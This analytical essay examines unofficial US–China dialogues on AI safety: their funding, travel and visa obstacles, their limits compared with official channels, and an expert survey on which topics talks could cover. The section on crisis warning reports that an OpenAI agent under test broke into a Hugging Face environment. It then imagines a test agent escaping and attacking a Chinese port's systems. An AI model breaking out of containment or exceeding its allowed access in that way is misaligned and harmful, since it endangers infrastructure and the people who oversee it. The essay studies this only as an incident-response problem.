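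Li's contrast does support a narrower point about official talks. Beijing suspended them in 2022 to punish Washington, which works only if Washington values them. The White House would have lost very little if Beijing had cancelled a scholars' meeting. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, are more hopeful about official channels, arguing that they last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both governments find them useful. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, but Beijing cancelled that agreement's meetings in August 2022 along with the rest. Regular meetings did not prevent this, though they may have made the channel easier to restore.

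Li also names three features of AI that favour cooperation among researchers. The first is shared risk, since a badly controlled system built in San Francisco could harm people in Shanghai. Climate change and nuclear war are also shared risks, yet talks on both were interrupted.

Li next points to the lack of a scientific body for AI like the UN's climate panel, which leaves researchers to assess the risks themselves. This was truer in 2023 than it is now, because the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, does part of this work. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) uses the report's categories of risk to propose an agenda for the official talks.

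Finally, Li points to a network of people who passed through Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI and now work at other institutions. Concordia AI, in Beijing, is the only Chinese institution on Li's list. If other channels closed, the network would help Western organisations keep in touch with one another and with Concordia AI, but it would not bring a delegation from Tsinghua.

### Does Beijing's permission matter more?

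Li's argument about independence fits the American participants better than the Chinese ones. Li concedes that Western researchers have to ask whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent analysis or an official message.

The convenors' own documents show how close some of the Chinese participants are to their government. The Chinese team list that Tsinghua CISS published in 2024 includes Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank that Western analysts generally link to the Ministry of State Security. In April 2022 the foreign ministry named Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies, CSIS's partner, a key partner for policy research for the fifth time since 2009. Such people are unlikely to attend a series of meetings with Americans on military technology against their government's wishes, so their attendance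 may signal that Beijing wants the contact, or at least does not mind it.

Both governments sometimes supported the talks. Kennedy (2024) thanked the State Department and China's foreign ministry for handling visas quickly for the 2023 scholars' meetings. Zhuang reports in *Chinese scholars visit Washington in attempt to spur academic exchanges* that the head of the ministry's North American department received the Americans in Beijing after the Chinese delegation came home from Washington. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador, publicly praised exchanges between think tanks.

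Chinese official media were also supportive in 2026. In May, the month of Trump's visit, CGTN ran an approving report on Track II dialogues and university exchanges, including an AI programme for Yale and Renmin University students in March. Just before the summit, the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called AI safety a challenge the two countries share, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

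Beijing seems to have allowed some unofficial talks even when relations were bad. The digital economy group met soon after the balloon affair, and Carnegie and CISS met while the tariffs were rising. The official freeze was also incomplete. Pacific Forum's *The Bali Summit* (2023) reports that after Pelosi's visit Chinese officials refused to speak to their American counterparts for almost two weeks, and that a thaw began in the third week of September. Scholars who met in the following months were therefore not defying a ban on contact.

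Beijing usually seems to leave such meetings alone, and the ones its own officials attend seem most exposed to politics. The Asia Society's dialogue, which party officials host, has had the longest gap between meetings of any series still running. Beijing's tolerance probably explains Chinese attendance better than private funding does, but the talks' independence explains how the American delegations kept going under an administration that had lost interest in AI safety.

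This conclusion is hard to prove because there is no public case of Beijing refusing a delegation permission to attend an AI dialogue. Without one, it is difficult to tell whether the government approves of a meeting or has not paid it much attention.

### Getting across the border

The most visible obstacles are at the borders. *U.S. Visa Vetting Policy Threatens Academic Exchanges* (Qi and Hu, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, reports that American border officers at Seattle-Tacoma airport questioned and turned away about 20 Chinese scholars with valid visas in the spring of 2026. China's foreign ministry then advised its citizens to avoid the airport. The scholars' destinations are unknown, according to Caixin Global's *The Absurd Reality of Rejecting Foreign Scholars at the Border* (2026), so there is no evidence that any of them was travelling to a dialogue. The commentary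 argues that entry now depends more on an officer's decision at the border than on a scholar's papers or invitation. Organisers therefore cannot be sure that a delegation will arrive, even if its members have visas.

Visa obstacles predate the current dispute over AI. In 2019 the South China Morning Post's *No China-US cold war but visa freeze puts mutual insight on ice* described failed visa applications and FBI interviews of Chinese academics. American authorities openly said they preferred to be cautious about influential scholars with ambiguous ties to the party-state. Those ties also make such scholars useful in Track II meetings, because people without access in Beijing have less to share.

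Americans also have trouble travelling to China. USCET (2026), the report of a working group at the US-China Education Trust, found that China had denied some American scholars visas because of the nature of their work. It also described a small number of exit bans, which stop foreigners from leaving China. Those few cases worry many researchers, families and university administrators who are not directly affected.

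Since 2025 Chinese AI researchers have also found it harder to leave China. That March, GZERO Media (2025) summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese officials were warning AI researchers and executives not to visit the United States. The officials feared that travellers would reveal technical information or that Washington would detain them as leverage. The warning was advice rather than a ban, and it applied only to the United States.

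By May 2026, people doing "advanced AI work" at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad, according to *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026), which drew on a Bloomberg report. Beijing had held the passports of academics, public employees and state company executives for years, but extending the controls to private founders and researchers was new. It was unclear whether the restrictions depended on a person's seniority or their job. Rules that took effect on 1 July also restrict companies from sending technical staff across borders, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

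These controls undo much of the advantage of a neutral venue. Meeting in Munich or Dubai avoids the need for an American visa, but a Chinese engineer subject to the controls still needs permission to leave China. Policy scholars seem to be less affected. Xiao appeared on stage with Edelman in Geneva in the summer of 2026, weeks after the Bloomberg report. The International Dialogues on AI Safety may be more affected, because their Chinese signatories have included people from Zhipu, ByteDance and StepFun. Their most recent meeting abroad was in London, a month before the new controls became public.

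This difference may explain an apparent contradiction in the evidence for 2026. By the end of August, rounds or workshops had taken place in Munich, Shanghai, London and Beijing. Yet Xiao warned on 3 September that chances for Chinese and American researchers to engage directly had become "increasingly limited". Xiao was concerned about scientists and technical experts, and meetings can go ahead with only policy people. Convenors have good reason to present their talks as healthy, so a convenor's warning that they are narrowing deserves more weight than the usual announcement of success.

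### The risks of attending

Xiao also wanted researchers to be able to take part without fearing that "future travel or academic exchanges could become more difficult" as a result. Xiao said companies and institutions also need protection from political and regulatory consequences, and proposed online platforms and third countries as safe venues. The essay gives no examples of a government punishing anyone for attending.

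Guest and colleagues had listed similar risks for both delegations in 2023. Outsiders may accuse participants of helping an adversary, and officials may see them as private citizens trying to conduct foreign policy. Employers may refuse to let staff attend for fear that they will reveal how to build more powerful systems. Some groups thought the Pugwash scientists were too friendly to communism, while others thought they weren't friendly enough. President Johnson's administration kept its distance from them to avoid political attacks.

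There is little evidence that American rules have directly obstructed AI dialogues. In the October 2024 text of the digital economy dialogue, the Chinese delegates complained that Washington was limiting talent exchanges and technical cooperation on AI (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025)). Li wants Congress to ensure that researchers do not lose funding for working with Chinese colleagues, and to invite Track II participants to give briefings. Both requests imply that Congress is suspicious of such work, but Li does not name a dialogue that lost money or members because of that suspicion. Li shows that the researchers who attend these talks and the analysts who brief Congress mostly belong to separate professional circles, so a dialogue that came under political attack in Washington might have few defenders there.

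Talks can also stall without any rule or threat. Xiao, who had already blamed sanctions for making the dialogue harder, asked both governments in 2026 not to announce new sanctions just before a meeting. The advice was about official talks, but it presumably reflects seven years of trying to run unofficial ones.

### A small group of funders

The same few sponsors appear repeatedly. Besides paying for the Brookings–Tsinghua rounds, Minderoo organised the September 2025 roundtable in New York and Berggruen hosted the AI scientists in Venice. The CSIS exchange with Peking University relied on the Henry Luce Foundation. The China-United States Exchange Foundation in Hong Kong says it supported the December 2025 talks on nuclear weapons and AI, and it has also paid for projects at Peking University's institute.

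If one of these foundations changed its priorities, two or three dialogues could be in trouble at the same time. The nuclear talks are a warning, because private money replaced only part of the Pentagon's support after 2019. Minderoo's commitment also depends heavily on Andrew Forrest, who traces the project to a conversation with a senior leader in the late 2010s.

### Dialogues that stopped

Most of what outsiders know about these talks comes from their organizers, who seldom announce when a meeting falls through. Confidentiality rules prevent participants from contradicting the organizers' accounts in detail. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs put "Held Successfully" in the titles of its readouts for August 2024 and February 2025, and CISS described the Dubai round in nearly the same words.

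In a rare admission, Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies said in its 2022 report that the pandemic had led it to postpone its main annual event, the North Pavilion Dialogue, until strategists from many countries could meet in person in 2023. The same report describes Scott Kennedy as the first American think-tank expert to visit mainland China since early 2020. This shows how little contact was left in 2022 for a political freeze to interrupt.

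The Wire China reported that US–China Track II dialogues also declined more broadly during Trump's first term and the pandemic, but had revived by January 2024. The nuclear talks ended during that decline, but there is no public list of the others. The Asia-Pacific survey of Track II series dates from 2008, so nobody can say what share of the dialogues active in 2018, for example, were still meeting in 2025.

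This matters for Li's argument, which is based on what the dialogues that lasted have in common. Private funding, shared fears and old friendships may have been just as common among those that ended. The Chinese People's Institute's own AI dialogue may be one that ended. At its third meeting, in February 2025, both delegations said they were willing to continue, according to the readout on Tencent News. There is no public sign of a fourth meeting. The group may have gone on meeting privately, or it may have stopped when the tariffs rose a few weeks later.

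## What unofficial talks can and cannot do in place of official ones

Governments use official talks to learn how the other side thinks, agree on terms, test proposals, pass messages, make commitments, check compliance and give warning in a crisis. When official talks stop during a freeze, unofficial talks that continue can do some of these things equally well, but others hardly at all.

### Seven functions of an official channel

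Scholars and former officials can learn how the other side thinks at least as well as diplomats can. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who takes part in talks on military AI, told NPR that his Chinese counterparts still saw their country as the underdog but now admitted that it was "not at parity in some of these areas" and said AI was too important not to discuss. A Chinese official would find that admission hard to make to American negotiators. Officials also waste chances to learn. On the Brookings podcast, Ryan Hass called the Geneva meeting of May 2024 "shambolic" and blamed poor diplomatic preparation.

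A good facilitator can also show each group how it looks to the other. Guest and colleagues retell a case from Jones, who wrote a handbook on Track II talks. Two groups each believed that their own politics were messy and the other's orderly, so each was waiting for the other to move first. Jones broke the deadlock by pointing this out. But participants learn how well-connected experts think, which is a good guide to what a government worries about and a poorer one to what its leader will decide.

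Unofficial talks can also test full proposals. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Steven Kelly and Mark Beall wrote that they had met Chinese counterparts in Shanghai and Beijing before the May 2026 summit and tried out frameworks for discussing loss of control. Kelly had worked on the National Security Council staff and Beall at the Pentagon, so they knew what Washington might accept. Because the talks were unofficial, a Chinese rejection would not have embarrassed the White House. The reliability of such a test depends on how well the Chinese participants know what their superiors would accept.

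Experts can do only part of the work of agreeing on what terms mean. The Brookings–Tsinghua glossaries put two definitions side by side, but neither government has to use them. In July 2026, Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". That September, Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat and now a fellow at the research organisation GovAI, warned in the newsletter ChinaTalk that such words may refer to protecting users or to protecting a country's own technology from foreigners. Scholars can write down both meanings, but they cannot stop two governments from signing a text that leaves the words undefined. Weeks after Kimmel's article, the two governments gave their new dialogue different names.

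Unofficial talks can carry messages, but the recipient may not know who sent them. At a closed Track II meeting held by the Carnegie Endowment in Singapore in April 2026, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic's staff for access to Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities had alarmed both governments, and the company refused. The request alarmed the National Security Council, and American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved it, according to TelecomLive's summary of a New York Times report, *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*.

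The message reached the White House, but officials there had to infer that it came from the Chinese government, and a private company had already answered it. Beijing may have wanted to discuss how both countries' defenders could use such models. If so, its request was refused and raised new suspicion. A diplomat making the same request would at least have known which government was being asked, and could have explained the reason for the request.

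Participants in unofficial talks cannot make commitments for their states. The best precedent for experts writing rules is a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where scientists drew up safety guidelines for experiments that combine genes from different organisms. Their recommendations took effect because public agencies with power over research adopted them, first the US National Institutes of Health and then similar bodies in other countries. In US–China talks on AI, two rival governments would have to adopt the experts' recommendations together. Experts had agreed by spring 2024 that a human must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but this became the position of both states only when their presidents affirmed it.

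Outsiders can check compliance only where the evidence is public. Concordia AI found that five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety evaluation results alongside any release in the past year, according to a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review. If Chinese companies promised to publish their tests, scholars anywhere could check whether they had, but could not tell whether the tests were any good or what the companies had built and not released.

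According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have been testing since April 2024 whether Anthropic's models could help people make nuclear or radiological weapons. The tests take place in a Top Secret environment, so a Chinese professor taking part in unofficial talks could not watch them.

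Chinese officials could not watch one either, so Track I talks are not much better placed to do this at present. In 2015 Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets "with the intent" of helping its companies. Kimmel considers the pledge unenforceable because neither government trusts the other to judge intent. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told a Brookings audience in October 2026 that arms control was the wrong framework for AI, partly because negotiators lack the data for it (China Daily).

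The seventh function is warning in a crisis. Unofficial contacts cannot perform it reliably, and the reasons are easiest to see in an example.

### A weekend incident, hour by hour

In 2026 an OpenAI agent under test reportedly broke into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Xiao, defenders contained it with help from an open-source model made by the Chinese developer Z.ai. Diplomacy wasn't needed because OpenAI and Hugging Face were free to talk to each other.

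Suppose a similar agent reached a Chinese port. At 09:00 on a Sunday in January, which is 20:00 on Saturday in Washington, the port's control systems begin to fail. An agent that an American company was testing has left its test environment and is breaking into one system after another from rented servers in a third country. The company has not noticed. Chinese officials can see a skilled attack from abroad, which might come from a criminal group, a company or the US military. The times below are guesses, but the order of events is realistic.

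| Time in China | Track II contact | Staffed official line | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday 10:00 | A Chinese official phones a scholar, who messages an American professor and waits | The Chinese duty officer sends the times, the systems affected and the attacking addresses, and an American duty officer acknowledges them | Speed |
| 12:00 | The professor sees the message and calls a former colleague in government and a friend at an AI company | American officials ask the leading developers to check the addresses against the agents they are running | Authority |
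| 14:00 | The friend's employer forbids comment; the former colleague says it was "probably a test that got out", and the professor passes this on | The company finds its agent and cuts off its access; Washington states that no government agency launched it | Authority |
| 17:00 | Chinese engineers ask how the agent got in, and the professor does not know | Washington sends enough technical detail to close the hole | Secrecy |
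| Monday 09:00 | Officials in Beijing are still weighing a second-hand assurance | The two governments set a date to review what happened | Authority |

The professor loses the first two hours because professors aren't paid to answer the phone on Saturday night. Meanwhile, the agent keeps working, and Chinese officials are already discussing who attacked them. Xiao warns that governments may have too little time and information to tell a technical failure from an attack before they retaliate.

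At 14:00 the professor and the American government give Beijing almost the same message, but it is worth much more coming from the government. If Washington had ordered the attack, it would want a friendly professor to call it an accident. Deniability makes Track II useful for testing proposals but useless for reassurance. A government can lie on an official line too, but it does so in its own name, and the other side will remember. The government can also follow up its statement by getting the company to shut the agent down, while the professor can only report that somebody probably will.

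The next problem is secrecy. To repair the port's systems, Chinese engineers need to know which weakness the agent used, but the same information would help anyone attack other ports, including American ones. Officials can decide to release this information and take responsibility for doing so. A participant who follows the guidelines for Track II meetings has promised not to share technical details, so stronger safeguards in the dialogue leave its members less able to help.

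If a Chinese agent attacked an American port, the Track II route would probably be even slower. The American professor could call a Chinese counterpart directly, but a scholar with close ties to the government would be unlikely to discuss such an incident without permission, and on a Sunday it could take hours to find someone to give it.

The official column applies only if both governments staff and answer the line, and there is reason to doubt that they would. Kimmel recounts that during the balloon episode of 2023, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the two militaries' emergency telephone link, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel fears that an AI hotline could go unused in the same way. In that case, an unofficial contact such as a scholar in Beijing might be able to find out why nobody was answering, or tell an official that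 the Americans were trying to get through.

A duty officer also needs somebody to ask. The Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, meaning that the people who understand the models are not the ones with the power to act. In Washington, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, knows the most about testing models, but it is not a regulator and its arrangements with companies are voluntary. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the center's new head after four days. The security agencies have more authority but less experience with models, so on a January weekend the American duty officer might spend an hour working out which agency should call the company. China also lacks a body with clear power to assess the risks of the most advanced systems.

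Several analysts have suggested how to make an official channel work. Ruhl (2024) argued for a hotline in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, published less than three weeks after the Geneva talks. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, later worked on a light but formal system for reporting incidents, described in Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Godek and Elmgren would add industry and cybersecurity representatives to the official groups, agree on definitions beforehand and review each incident afterwards. Xiao thinks naming an emergency contact in each relevant agency would be a more practical start. All these proposals depend on officials, but they also need the company experts and technical specialists that governments lack.

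Unofficial groups can do much of this work when there is no emergency. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams have practised containing invented accidents without first settling who caused them. Officials could use such exercises to draft the form that the Chinese duty officer sends at 10:00 and to decide who in Washington must read it. After an incident, engineers from both countries could discuss what failed with less fear of admitting fault on their governments' behalf.

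### Thirteen experts rate twelve topics

Kimmel's article in ChinaTalk also reports a small survey on what an official AI dialogue could achieve. Seven respondents were former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six were involved in Track II work on AI safety. Each rated twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and value. Feasibility was the chance that a government dialogue could make meaningful progress on the topic, given the many ways such dialogues fail. Value was the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

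The two groups broadly agreed that cooperation on these topics would be valuable, though the Track II group thought them more urgent. They differed much more on feasibility, with the Track II group more optimistic on nearly every topic. The former officials rated only two topics above 50% feasibility, presumably meaning above the middle of the scale. These were nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already made a statement, and using new AI models to find and close security holes in open-source software.

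Four topics led when Kimmel combined the scores for feasibility and value:

- the risk that current or coming AI models will help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or explosives;
- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks specific to non-state actors;
- nuclear risk.

Only nuclear risk is on both lists. The former officials rated the feasibility of the other three topics at 50% or less, so these topics are listed because of high scores for value, the Track II group's optimism, or both. Kimmel says they appeal because specialists can discuss them technically and neither government wants such weapons to spread.

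The survey is too small to support fine distinctions. With groups of six and seven, one person changing a rating by two points would move the group's average by about 0.3. Kimmel found the respondents through professional contacts and referrals, so other former officials might have answered differently. The official group was entirely American, so its feasibility scores are partly guesses about what Beijing would do.

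The gap between the groups is still informative because it fits their experience. Former officials have watched talks collapse over unrelated events, while Track II participants spend their time with Chinese experts who have chosen to come and who often share their fears. Track II participants may know better which dangers deserve attention, but former officials are probably better judges of what the two governments will do about them. Later the same month, the governments agreed to set up an alert line for AI incidents, which was not among the leading topics Kimmel listed, and neither group's ratings were much help in predicting it.

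Kimmel concludes that the AI safety community needs to "hone its messages" for officials tired by years of difficult talks. Kimmel cites Plan A as an example of excessive optimism. In that scenario, the two countries declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. Beijing might see the plan as a way to stop it from catching up.

### What supporters claim and critics fear

Participants in unofficial talks tend to make modest claims for them. Scott Kennedy thinks the talks buy time but do not fill a vacuum. He told NPR that the moment called for leadership from governments and that "what we're seeing is a vacuum". On the Brookings podcast, R. David Edelman described Track II as a place to explore "not policies, but ideas", with no more access than official negotiators have. He compared it to a United Nations group of experts on cybersecurity that he had taken part in, whose conclusions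 governments could adopt or ignore.

Kennedy's standard is harder to meet because gaining time helps only if governments use it, while ideas may still be useful years later. Between May 2024 and May 2026, governments did very little with that time on AI.

Edelman made a stronger argument for unofficial talks when he said there was "no state monopoly on AI". Private companies built the technology, so talks between governments leave out many of the people who understand it best. Track II meetings can include them, which will still be useful once officials are meeting regularly. Unofficial groups have seldom done so, which is one reason the Singapore meeting with Anthropic's staff attracted so much attention.

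Former officials tend to value talks for the insight they gain. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché, called dialogue with Chinese officials a matter of "self-preservation" for the United States (Chow). Unofficial talks provide insight more easily than anything else, so they are a reasonable substitute for this purpose when officials are not meeting. But the Chinese participants learn too, which leads to the critics' most concrete fear.

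Guest and Williams, writing for IAPS, divide this fear into two. Participants might spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it easier to control but also more useful to its owner. Participants might also reveal how capable their own country's systems are, which can expose a weakness. If a rival learned that the AI protecting a power grid was unreliable, it would know what to attack.

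Guest and colleagues, also at IAPS, advise organisers to keep discussions conceptual, ban technical specifics and choose participants who will respect the ban. Organisers could also leave out researchers who work on making models more powerful, unless the dialogue needs them. Guest and Williams's list of low-risk subjects includes a few technical ones, such as ways to detect that a system is behaving abnormally. Guest and colleagues think people overstate the danger of technical insights leaking, because researchers who want to share an insight can already publish it or present it at a conference, and those who think sharing it is wrong won't do so in a dialogue either.

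That reply is convincing for researchers who are free to publish, but weaker for staff at companies that keep their best models secret. Neither IAPS paper addresses the danger that spies will target attendees. Anthropic's refusal was the safeguard that mattered in Singapore, and a company that wanted good relations with its guests might have been less firm.

Guest and colleagues describe another way for safety talks to backfire. To explain why AI could cause a catastrophe, a speaker has to explain how powerful it may become, and some listeners will mainly want to have that powerful AI first. The paper's main safeguard is to keep the discussion on safety. The request for Mythos may be an example, although a think tank could also want the model in order to help Chinese banks find their own weaknesses.

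Some critics object to any talks with China. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he was not sure China was "a trustworthy partner" and expected an official AI channel to involve intellectual property theft. His concern also applies to unofficial talks, but the remedy is the same as for leaks, and the concern is at least as strong for an official channel, through which the government itself might hand over information. Others complain, according to Guest and Williams, that Washington has to make concessions just to get a meeting. That complaint hardly applies to Track II, where the US government need only issue visas.

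*AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market Washington think tank R Street, supports talks but warns against letting them drift towards enforceable limits on American companies. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, which also began with talks. Scholars in Track II talks cannot sign a treaty, but the scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety have repeatedly asked governments for such limits. A reader who opposes the limits therefore has reason to object to those meetings, however they are run.

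Kimmel reports a related worry about propaganda. Sceptics think Beijing gives up little in talks and benefits from delay, and Kimmel adds that either government may want to look like a "responsible power" while doing nothing. An unofficial meeting is less useful for this than a summit because it impresses fewer people, but it can still produce a flattering report in state media. Besides neutral funding, Guest and colleagues recommend inviting participants with different views of China. An agreed public summary also helps, since each side can then cite the same text.

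Kimmel accepts many of the sceptics' complaints but thinks some cooperation is worthwhile. In Kimmel's view, export controls can stay in the economic talks and the two governments will never agree on censorship, but they can work together on dangers to both countries, such as terrorists using AI to make weapons.

The concern that frequent meetings and warm statements can create a false sense of progress is harder to answer. Guest and colleagues want participants to understand how little influence their counterparts may have, so that nobody mistakes a scholar's agreement for a policy. This helps participants, but not a minister or journalist who sees only the press release.

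Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, wrote in his 2026 essay that there is "no substitute for direct government-to-government engagement", even if it starts modestly (Sullivan). Kyle Chan of Brookings said at the October 2026 event that what matters is a "green light from the top in China", because it tells everyone below that they may engage. Concordia AI counts twelve Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to Kimmel, but none of them could give that signal while the official dialogue lapsed.
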